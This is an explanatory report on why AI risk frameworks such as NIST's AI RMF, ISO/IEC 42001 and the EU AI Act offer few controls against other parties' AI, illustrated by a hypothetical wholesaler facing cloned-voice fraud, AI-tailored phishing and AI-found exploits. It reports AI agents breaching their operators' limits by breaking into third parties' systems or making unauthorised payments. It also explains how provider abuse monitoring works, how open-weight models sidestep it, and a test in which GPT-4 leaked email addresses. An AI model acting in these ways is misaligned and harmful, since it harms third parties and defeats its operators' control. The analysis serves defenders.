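# Why organisational AI risk frameworks have few controls for risks from other people's AI

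## How another party's AI becomes an organisation's risk

An external AI risk is a risk to an organisation from artificial intelligence (AI) that it does not build, buy or use. Someone else's AI can harm the organisation through ordinary routes such as an email, a phone call or a connection to one of its servers. AI risk frameworks give organisations guidance on finding, assessing and reducing risks from AI. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Most frameworks start from a list of the organisation's own AI systems, so external risks have no obvious place in them.

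A hypothetical wholesaler of plumbing parts has sixty employees. Three people handle its accounts, its chief executive speaks at trade fairs, and customers order through a website that runs on bought software. A contractor looks after the computers one day a week. Nobody at the firm uses AI, so its list of AI systems would be empty, but other people's AI could still harm it in at least three ways.

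A bookkeeper gets an email that seems to come from a regular supplier. It mentions a real delivery and asks her to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. This is spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. Tailoring takes research, and AI can do much of it. In March 2026, MITRE, a US non-profit, added an entry on this to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. The entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), describes how attackers ask chatbots to work out from public information who works at a target, what technology it runs, and which business relationships would make a plausible pretext. According to MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026), attackers also use AI to translate a message into the recipient's language or to copy the style of a sender the recipient trusts. The message may therefore lack the clumsy wording that many people look for in a fraudulent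 email.

The second threat is a phone call in the chief executive's voice, asking for an urgent payment. The attacker can use voice cloning, which generates speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of them. A few seconds of public audio from a speech, podcast or earnings call can be enough, according to MITRE's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing*, so a recording of one trade-fair talk could suffice. The audio-visual entry in MITRE's *Generate Content* also includes voices altered in real time during a live conversation, which would let the caller answer the bookkeeper's questions.

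Unlike the first two attacks, the third does not depend on an employee believing something. An attacker uses an AI model to search the code behind the ordering website, finds a flaw that nobody had noticed, and turns it into an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to attack the system. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that attackers can use such discoveries at greater speed and scale than before. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gave similar advice in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing reports that the time needed to turn a flaw into an exploit can shrink from months to hours. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and each fix that a software maker publishes is another update for its customers to install. Britain's cyber agency has told organisations to prepare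 for a surge of urgent updates, as reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. This would add noticeably to the workload of a firm whose contractor comes in on Thursdays, even if the firm has never used the AI that found the flaws.

None of these attacks is new in kind. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes AI as magnifying the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. The objection that these are old cybersecurity risks, and that calling them AI risks adds nothing, is partly right, because the bookkeeper usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the email, and her employer loses the same money either way. But the firm chose its existing defences with the older attacks in mind. If convincing messages become cheap to produce, or if the time between a flaw's discovery and its use shrinks, someone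 has to redo the firm's risk estimates. Giving someone that job matters more than whether the firm files the risk under "AI" or "cybersecurity".

### Building, using and being exposed

An organisation can be an AI provider, which develops a model and offers it to others, or a deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work. It can also be neither, and only be exposed to a system that someone else provides or deploys. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, makes nearly the same distinction. It calls providers and deployers "AI actors", and any person, group or organisation affected by the use of a system an "AI subject". According to the paper, subjects bear the harm, and actors are the ones who can prevent it.

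An organisation targeted with another party's AI can still do a good deal to protect itself, but it lacks the options open to the AI's provider or deployer. A provider can retrain a model, restrict it or close a customer's account. A deployer can change the settings, pick another product or stop using AI altogether. The wholesaler can do none of this to the model that cloned its chief executive's voice. It can only change its own practices, such as how it approves payments, how fast it updates its software and what its staff do when a call seems urgent. Advice to test a model for errors or document its training data doesn't help it.

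An organisation can be in more than one of these positions at once. A bank might build its own fraud-scoring model, buy a chatbot for customers and receive cloned-voice calls. External risk, in the sense used here, excludes AI that the organisation bought, knowingly or not. If an AI feature in the wholesaler's accounting package miscalculates tax, for example, that risk is not external.

NIST uses a comparable division in its draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity. The *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* separates securing an organisation's own AI, using AI for defence, and protecting the enterprise from AI, and it allows that some organisations may not yet use AI. When NIST released the draft in December 2025, Barbara Cuthill, one of its authors, said that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three. NIST has since retitled the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* uses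 "SI", for "super intelligence", where the draft had "AI".

The other party may be a criminal who wants money, or a state that might care less about the wholesaler's bank account than about reaching a customer's network through the wholesaler's. GAO reports that state and non-state actors attack government and private systems thousands of times a day.

The other party may also be a company that meant no harm. AI agents are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal, and they sometimes do things nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint guide from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), calls some of these cases "control incidents". In a control incident, an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An outside party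 may or may not be harmed, and the guide's examples include breaking into a third party's computers and making unauthorised financial transactions. To the wholesaler, the damage could look just like a crime. The remedies differ, because the wholesaler has no fraudster to pursue but may well have an identifiable company to hold responsible.

### Registers, controls and owners

Organisations usually keep track of risks in a risk register. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide, adopt the US government's definition of it as a repository of risk information, including what the organisation learns about each risk over time. In practice it is often a table with one row per risk. Their sample register for a whole enterprise has a row that would cover the email and the phone call:

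| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | A social engineering attack on the workforce leads to a breach or loss |
| Likelihood | High |
| Impact | High for reputation, medium for the organisation's mission, medium for operating costs |
| Exposure | High |
| Response | Update security training; start a phishing training service; update email security products |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
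| Status | Open |

"Social engineering" here means manipulating people instead of machines. "Exposure" combines likelihood and impact, and some registers calculate it by multiplying the two. In another of the guide's samples, a computer stolen from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, giving an exposure of 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The guide rates that as low, and the response is to accept the risk and spend nothing. The numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic shows how someone else's AI can raise a firm's exposure without appearing in its register. If voice cloning makes a fraudulent call three times as likely, exposure triples even though the possible loss stays the same, and an earlier decision to accept the risk may no longer be justified.

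The risk register row works without any reference to AI because it starts from something that could go wrong, whereas an AI framework would typically start from a system the organisation has. A general risk register can therefore include external AI risks, provided somebody thinks to enter them and keeps the estimates current.

The responses in the row are candidate controls. A control is a specific, checkable measure that lowers a risk. For example, a rule that accounts staff must ring a supplier on the number already on file before changing its bank details is a control, because an auditor can ask for the record of the calls. "Staff should be vigilant" is too vague to check. Quinn and colleagues distinguish security controls, which protect information and the systems that hold it, from internal controls, which give an organisation's leaders reasonable assurance that it is meeting its objectives.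 The phone call looks more like an internal control, because it protects the firm's money and would be just as necessary if all the firm's computers were secure.

This affects the last important field, the owner. A risk owner is the person or body answerable for a risk and for the money and decisions needed to reduce it. The sample row gives the risk to the chief information security officer, who can buy training and email filters but may have no authority over how the finance department releases payments. The wholesaler has no such officer. The risk could go to the head of accounts, the contractor or the chief executive, and unless somebody assigns it, it will probably have no owner.

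### Where each defence acts

Attacks like these roughly follow the same sequence. The attacker researches the target, prepares the material, and then sends the message, makes the call or launches the exploit. An employee or a machine responds, and the organisation loses money or data. The defences fall into three groups, which are easiest to tell apart by where in this sequence they act.

The earliest control is provider-side abuse monitoring, in which an AI provider checks how its customers use its models and bans or reports abusers. It acts while attackers are still preparing, when the target can do little to stop them. MITRE classes writing AI-assisted lures as "pre-compromise" activity, which preventive controls cannot easily stop because it happens outside the target's defences and largely out of its sight.

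Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how this works on Azure OpenAI, a service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Software classifiers check customers' prompts and the models' answers for harmful content and grade its severity. A second system looks for patterns across a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears or repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. Flagged material may then go to an automated review, often by another AI model, and in some cases to a Microsoft employee. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. A customer can lose access for severe or repeated abuse.

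The firm that the customer was targeting has no part in this procedure. Customers who handle very sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. A polite request to update bank details also looks harmless, so a classifier that reads only the text has little evidence of fraud. An attacker can avoid the provider's monitoring entirely by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers.

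Detection happens when the attack arrives, and means telling a malicious message, call or action from a legitimate one. People or software can do it, such as the bookkeeper who thinks the email looks odd or the filter that blocks it. Detection can miss an attack or flag something legitimate as malicious (a false positive), and a firm that handles hundreds of real invoices will not tolerate many false positives. MITRE advises defenders against relying on "atomic indicators", which are single clues such as a known bad address. The advice makes sense if AI lets an attacker vary such details with almost no effort.

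Friction acts later, when the employee may already believe the story but the money has not yet gone. It is a deliberate step or delay, such as a call-back or a payment hold, that works whether or not anyone notices the deception. Even if the bookkeeper is convinced by her chief executive's voice, the transfer still waits for a second person's approval. Friction also delays every genuine payment, and it depends on people carrying it out properly. A call-back protects nobody if the bookkeeper dials the number in the fraudulent email. All three responses in the sample register row try to improve detection, so none of them holds up the payment once an employee believes the caller.

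The software flaw fits this scheme less neatly. Watching the network for suspicious behaviour is detection. A second login step or a network divided into segments is a kind of friction, since it hinders intruders whether or not anyone has spotted them. Patching belongs to none of the three families, since installing the update removes the flaw altogether. NCSC New Zealand recommends patching together with the other measures.

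### What each kind of evidence can support

Evidence about these threats and defences comes from very different kinds of document. In a controlled experiment, researchers might train a random half of a company's employees, then send everyone the same mock phishing email. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in click rate (the share of recipients who click the link) is due to the training. This is strong evidence of cause, but only for those employees and that email, and a click doesn't necessarily lead to a lost payment.

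The text of a framework can show what organisations are asked to do, but not whether they do it or whether it helps. A case report shows that a type of attack has happened and sometimes which step let it through. Case reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because firms seldom publicise attacks they stopped and cannot report attacks they never noticed.

Companies' own reports are harder to weigh. An AI provider knows things about the accounts it has banned that no outsider can know, but it decides what to publish and can count only the abuse it caught. Annual reports have a different slant because they are written for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that US companies must disclose material risks and may be liable for misstatements, which is a reason to take the filings seriously. However, "material" means important to a reasonable investor, so a filing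 has to cover harm to others only if that harm could cost the company money. An AI provider can leave fraud against a plumbing wholesaler out of its filing without breaking any rule, and the wholesaler would learn nothing about its own risk from the omission.

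## What AI risk frameworks cover: evidence from their texts

An organisation looking for guidance on AI risk will probably come across NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and the European Union's AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) identifies these three as the most important for organisations working across borders. NIST has also published a companion to its framework that covers generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. None of the four appears to include guidance on how a firm like the plumbing wholesaler can defend itself against a cloned voice, although the NIST companion lists such impersonation among the risks of AI.

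### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST released its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is meant to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems to manage the risks and make those systems more trustworthy. Like Allmendinger and colleagues, NIST calls these organisations "AI actors", and it describes them as the framework's primary audience. The wholesaler is not one of them, so the framework was not written with it in mind.

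The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context and possible impacts of an AI system, "measure" covers the assessment of its risks, and "manage" covers the response. Each function is divided into numbered subcategories, which briefly describe what an organisation should have in place. In *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST tells AI actors to manage risk "in the AI systems they develop, deploy, or use". If a system poses an unacceptable risk, they should stop developing and deploying it until they can manage that risk, but the wholesaler cannot stop the development or deployment of a fraudster's voice cloner.

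The framework's guidance on third-party risks does not extend to criminals, because NIST's *Appendix A* defines third parties as the vendors, developers and evaluators who supply an organisation with data, models or services. NIST also points out that the people an AI system harms are not always its users, but it is referring to harm that an organisation's AI does to other people, rather than harm that other people's AI does to the organisation.

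NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1), a 2024 companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, goes into more detail about attackers than the framework does. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, information security, includes lower barriers to hacking, malware and phishing, partly because AI can find and exploit software flaws automatically. Another, information integrity, includes the risk that generative models can help malicious actors produce fraudulent content that impersonates other people. So by July 2024 NIST had named all three of the wholesaler's threats as AI risks.

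The profile then suggests more than 200 actions, each tagged with the risks it relates to. About fifty are tagged as information security, and nearly all of these concern an AI system that the organisation builds, runs or buys. For example, an organisation should keep an inventory of its generative AI systems, make sure it can deactivate them, and put security requirements into its supplier contracts. Only one action mentions phishing. It recommends red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to see whether the organisation's own AI could help someone write better phishing messages. If AI providers do this well, the wholesaler may receive fewer convincing phishing emails.

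A few of NIST's suggested actions are worded loosely enough to cover other people's AI. One is to develop tests to identify AI-generated content that people might mistake for human work. Others are to trace where digital content came from, check digital signatures and look for patterns of manipulation. A bank could apply these ideas to incoming calls and documents, although NIST lists them among the tasks of AI developers and testers. Another is to use threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) to anticipate risks from generative AI systems, and NIST does not specify whose.

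On a generous reading, the profile offers some detection and a prompt to think about attackers. It suggests no steps that would slow payment fraud, such as calling a supplier back, getting a second approval or holding a payment, and it does not suggest installing software updates faster. NIST has a separate draft on the deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, including for cyberattacks, but it covers reducing the risk across the AI lifecycle, in which the target of an attack plays no part.

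NIST is revising the 2023 framework. It has published little about the new version except that work is in progress and that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those deletions would fill the gap. Removing references to misinformation could widen it slightly, because the profile's suggestions on identifying AI-generated content are all tagged as information integrity, a risk that NIST discusses largely in terms of misinformation and disinformation. However, the White House named the 2023 framework and not the profile, so those suggestions may well survive.

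### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it offers certification. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between. According to Dhiman, Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Dhiman groups the controls instead of listing each one, and the groups include data, human oversight, system lifecycles, security and suppliers. Another annex lists sources of risk specific to AI, such as a model whose performance drifts over time or whose outputs nobody can explain. None of the groups of controls is about outsiders' AI, though an individual control could perhaps apply to it.

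ISO/IEC 42001 recognises "AI subjects" as one of several roles, alongside providers, producers, customers, partners and authorities. The wholesaler would probably count as a subject when it receives the cloned-voice call, but this doesn't help it much, because the standard governs how an organisation manages its own AI. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, similarly read the standard's scope as covering those who provide and operate AI systems. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a company governs its AI carefully, but not that its accounts department would question an urgent call in the boss's voice.

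The EU AI Act is binding law, in force since August 2024. It places duties on the providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, which depend mostly on what a system is for. The Act bans some uses outright. For high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets credit, it requires risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some other systems must meet transparency requirements, and the rest are largely unregulated. The cybersecurity requirement protects the high-risk AI system itself, not firms that someone might attack using another AI system.

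Being the target of an AI-assisted fraud does not give a firm any of the Act's four roles. There are good reasons to put legal duties on the companies that can change a product instead. The Act also has separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models, which could make some attackers' tools harder to abuse. But the wholesaler could comply with the Act by doing nothing, and complying would not make it safer.

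The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, mainly changes the AI Act's timetable. Dhiman reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems move from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products move to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. These bans show that EU legislators will sometimes target a specific misuse of AI against outsiders. Dhiman mentions no similar ban on cloning a voice to obtain a payment, and such a ban would probably not deter people who are already committing fraud.

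### Following a cloned-voice call through the NIST framework

Suppose the wholesaler's chief executive wants to use NIST's framework to prepare for voice cloning. The table shows how seven of the subcategories in the generative AI profile relate to this threat.

| Subcategory | What it involves | What happens to the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern 1.6 | Keeping an inventory of the organisation's AI systems | The firm has none, so the inventory is empty |
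| Govern 6.1 | Setting policies for AI risks from third parties | The caller is not a supplier, so there is no contract to tighten |
| Map 1.1 | Documenting the AI system's intended purpose, users and setting | The firm does not know which voice-cloning tool the caller will use |
| Map 5.1 | Estimating the likelihood and size of each impact, using sources such as public incident reports | The firm could do this |
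| Measure 2.7 | Evaluating the AI system's security and resilience | The firm has no system to evaluate |
| Manage 1.3 | Planning responses to the high-priority risks found under "map" | A call-back rule would fit here |
| Govern 4.3 | Enabling AI testing, incident identification and information sharing | The suggested incident report starts with a system ID, which the firm cannot supply |

The exercise ends at the first row if the chief executive treats the inventory as the list of things to assess, because the inventory is empty. If the chief executive carries on anyway, two of the later steps work quite well. Under Map 5.1, the firm could use reports of similar frauds to estimate how likely a fraudulent call is and how much it might lose. Manage 1.3 allows the firm to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, so it could adopt a call-back rule, buy insurance, stop taking payment instructions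 by phone or accept the risk.

The chief executive could therefore make a small repair by adding a line to the inventory, such as "voice cloning, used by outsiders against our accounts staff", and then applying the framework's later steps to it. The framework allows this, since it is voluntary and NIST meant it to be flexible. However, it does not prompt the chief executive to add the line, and anyone who did would still have to find suitable controls elsewhere.

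In *Framing Risk*, NIST advises against considering AI risks in isolation and recommends managing them along with cybersecurity and other enterprise risks. A firm that followed this advice might well enter the cloned voice in its general risk register, once somebody had thought of it. But NIST's examples of overlapping risks concern the organisation's own AI, such as the privacy of training data, the energy that computing requires and the security of the system and its data, so they are unlikely to remind a reader of voice cloning.

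### What larger comparisons looked for

Four documents are a small sample, so it helps to look at broader reviews. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 that proposed structured lists of measures against AI risks. They extracted 831 measures and grouped similar ones together, revising the groups three times as they added documents. They tried using language models for the extraction, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed measures, so people did the final work. The result is a taxonomy with 23 subcategories in four categories:

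| Category | Measures | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protecting a model's parameters from theft, watermarking AI-generated media |
| Operational process | 295 | Audits, checks on who may use a model, monitoring for misuse |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Documentation, incident reports, access for outside researchers |

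The remaining 16 measures fitted nowhere.

None of the 23 subcategories covers defending an organisation against other people's AI. The closest is probably "content safety controls", which includes detecting and labelling AI-generated content, but its examples are mostly things a provider does, such as watermarking and restricting the creation of deepfakes. Incident reporting includes networks for sharing information about cyber threats, which a targeted organisation could join. The 16 leftover measures, which include avoiding hype and testifying to policymakers, don't contain a defence for targets either.

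A few of the 831 measures may still help a target, because Saeri and colleagues could have filed them under broader headings. But they gave separate subcategories to groups as small as eight measures, so a sizeable group of defences for targets would probably have had its own. The choice of documents is a bigger limitation. Saeri and colleagues looked for well-known documents, and most of those they found were about developing or deploying the most capable AI systems. The 13 documents include a California bill to regulate AI developers and an index that grades AI companies on safety, both of which are unlikely to contain advice for an accounts department. NIST's generative AI profile alone supplied 203 of the measures, nearly a quarter. The scan is good evidence of what prominent AI safety documents contain, but it can't rule out useful advice elsewhere.

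Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the documents they reviewed pay less attention to purchasers, users and affected communities, and they call for research on what these groups can do. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), also mentions people who are subject to others' use of AI, giving the example of a shopper who has to talk to a retailer's AI assistant to return a faulty item. This is a mild form of external AI risk, but unlike a fraudster, the retailer is a legitimate business that the shopper can complain to.

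They also call for a map from each measure to the risks it addresses, because many measures do not specify any. Seven of the 13 documents, including NIST's profile, already link measures to risks explicitly, but such links are not enough. For example, NIST's profile tags the inventory of an organisation's own AI with "information security", the same risk under which it describes attackers' use of AI for phishing. Going by its tags, the profile has dozens of measures for that risk, but hardly any of them would help the recipient of a phishing email. A useful map would also have to record who can carry out each measure and whose AI it acts on.

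A much larger review, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), has a similar limitation. It classified more than 950 laws, policies and other AI governance documents by the risks, sectors and actors they cover. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where some of the team work, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the model they selected to classify the whole collection. In the preliminary results, the best-covered risks were governance failures, security weaknesses of AI systems and attacks on them, and lack of transparency. Risks from interactions between AI systems were among the least covered, and real estate was among the least covered sectors.

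Security ranks high, but the category's label, "AI system security vulnerabilities & attacks", suggests that it is about the security of AI systems themselves rather than AI-assisted attacks. CSET's summary also does not distinguish between harm caused by an organisation's own AI and harm caused by someone else's. And a document can cover a risk by discussing it without offering any control, as NIST's profile does with impersonation.

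Two comparisons from 2026 look for gaps between frameworks, but neither looks for missing controls on risks from other people's AI. Dhiman examines where NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ, for instance because one is law and another is voluntary. Dhiman's proposal for combining them starts with a central AI inventory, so an organisation that adopted it would still miss the cloned voice at that step. The two worked examples, a system that helps radiologists prioritise scans and one that scores loan applicants, are both AI that the organisation itself deploys.

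Salahuddin and colleagues compare five frameworks, three of them for cybersecurity or IT governance, with ten causes of failure in public bodies. Their definition of failure includes cybersecurity problems only if they come from the organisation's own adoption of AI, so it leaves out attacks by strangers. They do find a related problem with "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval, which often don't appear on any register. Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that none of the five frameworks has controls for these tools. If so, registers can miss AI inside an organisation as well as outside it. Their ratings need some caution, because they wrongly credit NIST's framework with an "Explain" function.

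### Possible reasons for the gap

The frameworks' texts show what they cover much more clearly than why. NIST does, however, partly explain the coverage of its generative AI profile. The public working group that advised on the profile concentrated on four topics: governance, the origin of digital content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST says the suggested actions mainly address those topics for this reason, and that future versions will add more. Payment procedures and software updates were not among the four, and NIST does not say whether anyone proposed them.

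Other explanations rely more on inference. One is that the frameworks grew out of work on responsible AI, which is about what an organisation owes to other people. NIST's *Executive Summary* gives this some support. It describes risk management as a key part of developing and using AI responsibly, and borrows a definition of social responsibility that concerns the effects of an organisation's decisions on society and the environment. Someone who starts from what an organisation owes to others will look for biased decisions and privacy violations, and may never ask what other people's AI could do to the organisation. But we can't tell from the text whether NIST considered external risks and set them aside or didn't think of them.

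Timing may also have contributed. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes an 18-month process with more than 240 contributing organisations, so much of the work on the 2023 framework came before generative AI tools were in wide use. Timing cannot explain the same gap in the 2024 profile, which says that AI could help with phishing and impersonation, but most of its suggestions are for the organisation's own systems.

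A more mechanical explanation is that the frameworks treat the AI system as the thing to manage. This focus could have carried over between NIST's documents, because NIST arranged the profile's actions under the subcategories of the 2023 framework, many of which refer to "the AI system". A call-back rule would have had no obvious place among them, although it could have gone under Manage 1.3. The explanation is less convincing for the frameworks in general, because ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing an organisation's processes, not individual systems, yet it seems to have the same gap. The frameworks all deal with AI the organisation is responsible for, but saying that they therefore leave out everyone else's is close to restating the gap.

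Auditing might also be part of the reason, since certificates and legal compliance depend on evidence that somebody can check. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that naming a risk is the easy part and that an auditor has to turn it into a test of a real system. They work for Eticas, an AI auditing firm, so they have an interest in this view. Their example uses published test results for a version of GPT-4 that had received personal email addresses earlier in a conversation. The model disclosed none of them when only asked, but did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a disclosure and in 84% after seeing three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues convert those figures into severity scores and give the model an E, the lowest grade.

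The wholesaler could not do anything like this with a fraudster's voice cloner, because it would not know which tool the fraudster used. But the controls that would protect it, such as the call-back rule, are in its own accounts department, where an auditor can check them. NIST's framework omits these controls even though it has no certification scheme. The need for something to audit may explain why frameworks contain no tests of attackers' AI, but it doesn't explain why they lack controls to protect targets.

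Finally, the authors may have assumed that cybersecurity guidance already covered such attacks. NIST's profile describes information security as "a mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices", which is consistent with that assumption but doesn't show that they made it. NIST's later draft, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), does cover protecting the enterprise from AI, and it builds on the agency's cybersecurity framework instead of its AI framework.

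## Guidance that does address attackers' use of AI

The best evidence against a gap comes from cybersecurity guidance. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), last updated in 2024, is voluntary guidance on managing cybersecurity risk. It lists 106 outcomes for an organisation to aim for, such as keeping an inventory of its hardware, authenticating its users and containing incidents, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is to identify and record threats from inside and outside the organisation. The plumbing wholesaler could record the email, the phone call and the software flaw under that outcome without owning any AI.

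NIST is also writing a supplement about AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, considers what AI changes about each of the 106 outcomes. It covers the same three areas as the project overview, under the names "Secure" (the organisation's own AI), "Defend" (AI for defence) and "Thwart" (attackers' AI). The intended readers include any organisation that wants to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, which includes the wholesaler even though it has no AI.

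### How much the Thwart column adds

Each outcome has a row in a table and a code, such as PR.AT-01 for the first outcome on awareness and training under "protect". For each of the three areas, a column gives the priority that Megas and colleagues propose, their comments on what AI changes, and references. Priority 1 outcomes are those an organisation should normally deal with first, and priority 2 outcomes should come next. They call priority 3 "foundational" and stress that this does not mean low priority. They describe the priorities as subjective, based on field observations and expert opinion, and expect organisations to adjust them.

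Where Megas and colleagues find nothing specific to AI, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that the organisation's existing security work is enough. A hand count of the Thwart column gives these totals:

| Function | Outcomes | Priority 1 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 31 | 3 | 22 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 18 |
| Protect | 22 | 9 | 12 |
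| Detect | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Respond | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 106 | 24 | 73 |

The phrase therefore appears in 69% of the entries, though one of the 73 has "patches" instead of "practices", presumably a misprint. In the Secure column it appears in a little under 60, so Megas and colleagues seem to think that an organisation's own AI changes its security work more than attackers' AI does.

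But the 69% makes the column look emptier than it is. The phrase appears in all 38 of the priority 3 entries and 27 of the 44 at priority 2, but in only 8 of the 24 at priority 1. So Megas and colleagues do add something about AI for two-thirds of the outcomes they consider most urgent. Of the 73 entries that contain the phrase, 34 also give a reason or refer the reader to the Defend column, and a few of these include advice of their own. For example, the entry on escalating incidents recommends automatically blocking or isolating affected systems.

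### Identity, training and incident plans

All six outcomes on identity and access (PR.AA) rely on standard practice. Two of them, managing credentials and limiting what each user may do, are priority 1. Megas and colleagues explain why they expect no change for two others, authenticating users (PR.AA-03) and protecting the messages one system sends another to confirm a user's identity (PR.AA-04). They expect AI to make it easier for attackers to obtain credentials, "but the way that these attacks are mitigated remains the same".

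This is plausible for computer logins, since a physical security key works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email. However, neither entry has any AI-specific references yet, so the claim rests on the judgement of Megas and colleagues. It also covers only part of the wholesaler's problem, because the bookkeeper who recognises her chief executive's voice on the phone is authenticating him without a login system.

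The outcome closest to a payment check is PR.AA-05, on access permissions. It includes separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For example, banking software might require one employee to enter a transfer and another to release it. But in the Thwart column, Megas and colleagues apply the outcome to attackers who steal credentials, for instance by guessing passwords on a large scale. They do not discuss an authorised employee who is tricked into making a payment.

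The draft adds more on training. Under PR.AT-01, which is priority 1, it recommends that all staff have access to training on new AI-enabled threats, including spear phishing. PR.AT-02, also priority 1, covers specialists, and there the draft adds that incident responders need to learn to recognise AI-enabled attacks, possibly through simulations. The draft mentions training again under the outcome on identifying threats, where it explicitly includes AI-generated audio and video. So its main answer to the wholesaler's first two threats is detection by employees. Field experiments can show how well such training works.

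The draft's high priority for training probably came more from experts and workshop participants than from earlier guidance. For a workshop in September 2025, NIST reviewed published advice on AI security from organisations such as Google, MITRE and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and scored from 0 to 1 how much it emphasised each part of the CSF. Risk assessment scored 1.00 and identity and access 0.83, but training scored only 0.08 (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions*, 2025). These scores are rough, because NIST meant them only to prompt discussion.

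Incident response plans (ID.IM-04) are priority 2. Standard practice applies here too, but Megas and colleagues add that plans should keep up with changes in AI-enabled attacks and with which defences have worked against them. They expect more frequent updates because the attacks are fast. Under a separate outcome on carrying out the plan, they call for quicker coordination with outside parties. For the wholesaler, that could mean keeping the bank's fraud number to hand and ringing it within minutes of a suspicious payment.

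They also recommend, at priority 1, that investigators look for signs that an attacker used AI. This would not get the wholesaler's money back, but it might improve the estimates in the risk register if investigators could tell whether AI was used. A well-written email is weak evidence either way.

### Software flaws and payments

The Thwart column is most useful on the third threat, the flaw in the ordering website. Under ID.RA-01 (priority 1), Megas and colleagues write that organisations may have to find and fix flaws faster than their earlier policies required. Under ID.RA-08, they recommend giving higher priority to responses to newly disclosed flaws, because attackers with AI can exploit them quickly and at scale. They also recommend extra code scanning and replacing unmaintained software.

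They do not give a number of days, partly because the CSF describes outcomes and leaves each organisation to choose its own controls. But an auditor can't check "faster" the way they can check "critical updates within three days". The wholesaler's contractor would still have to choose a deadline, ideally using evidence on how soon attackers exploit new flaws.

The column has even less on payments. None of the 106 Thwart entries mentions calling a supplier back, holding a payment or asking a second person to approve it, probably because Megas and colleagues limit the draft to cybersecurity. A bookkeeper who logs in properly and sends money to the wrong account may not have broken any security rule. NIST's AI framework has no call-back rule, and such a rule arguably falls outside the cybersecurity profile too, because it is a finance procedure.

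### The draft's status

NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to the news site Cybersecurity Dive, NIST had already consulted a community of more than 6,500 people. It held three more online sessions in April and May 2026 on the profile's content and ease of use. On 14 November 2026, NIST's project page still listed the status of the document, now called the Cyber SI Profile, as "Reviewing Comments".

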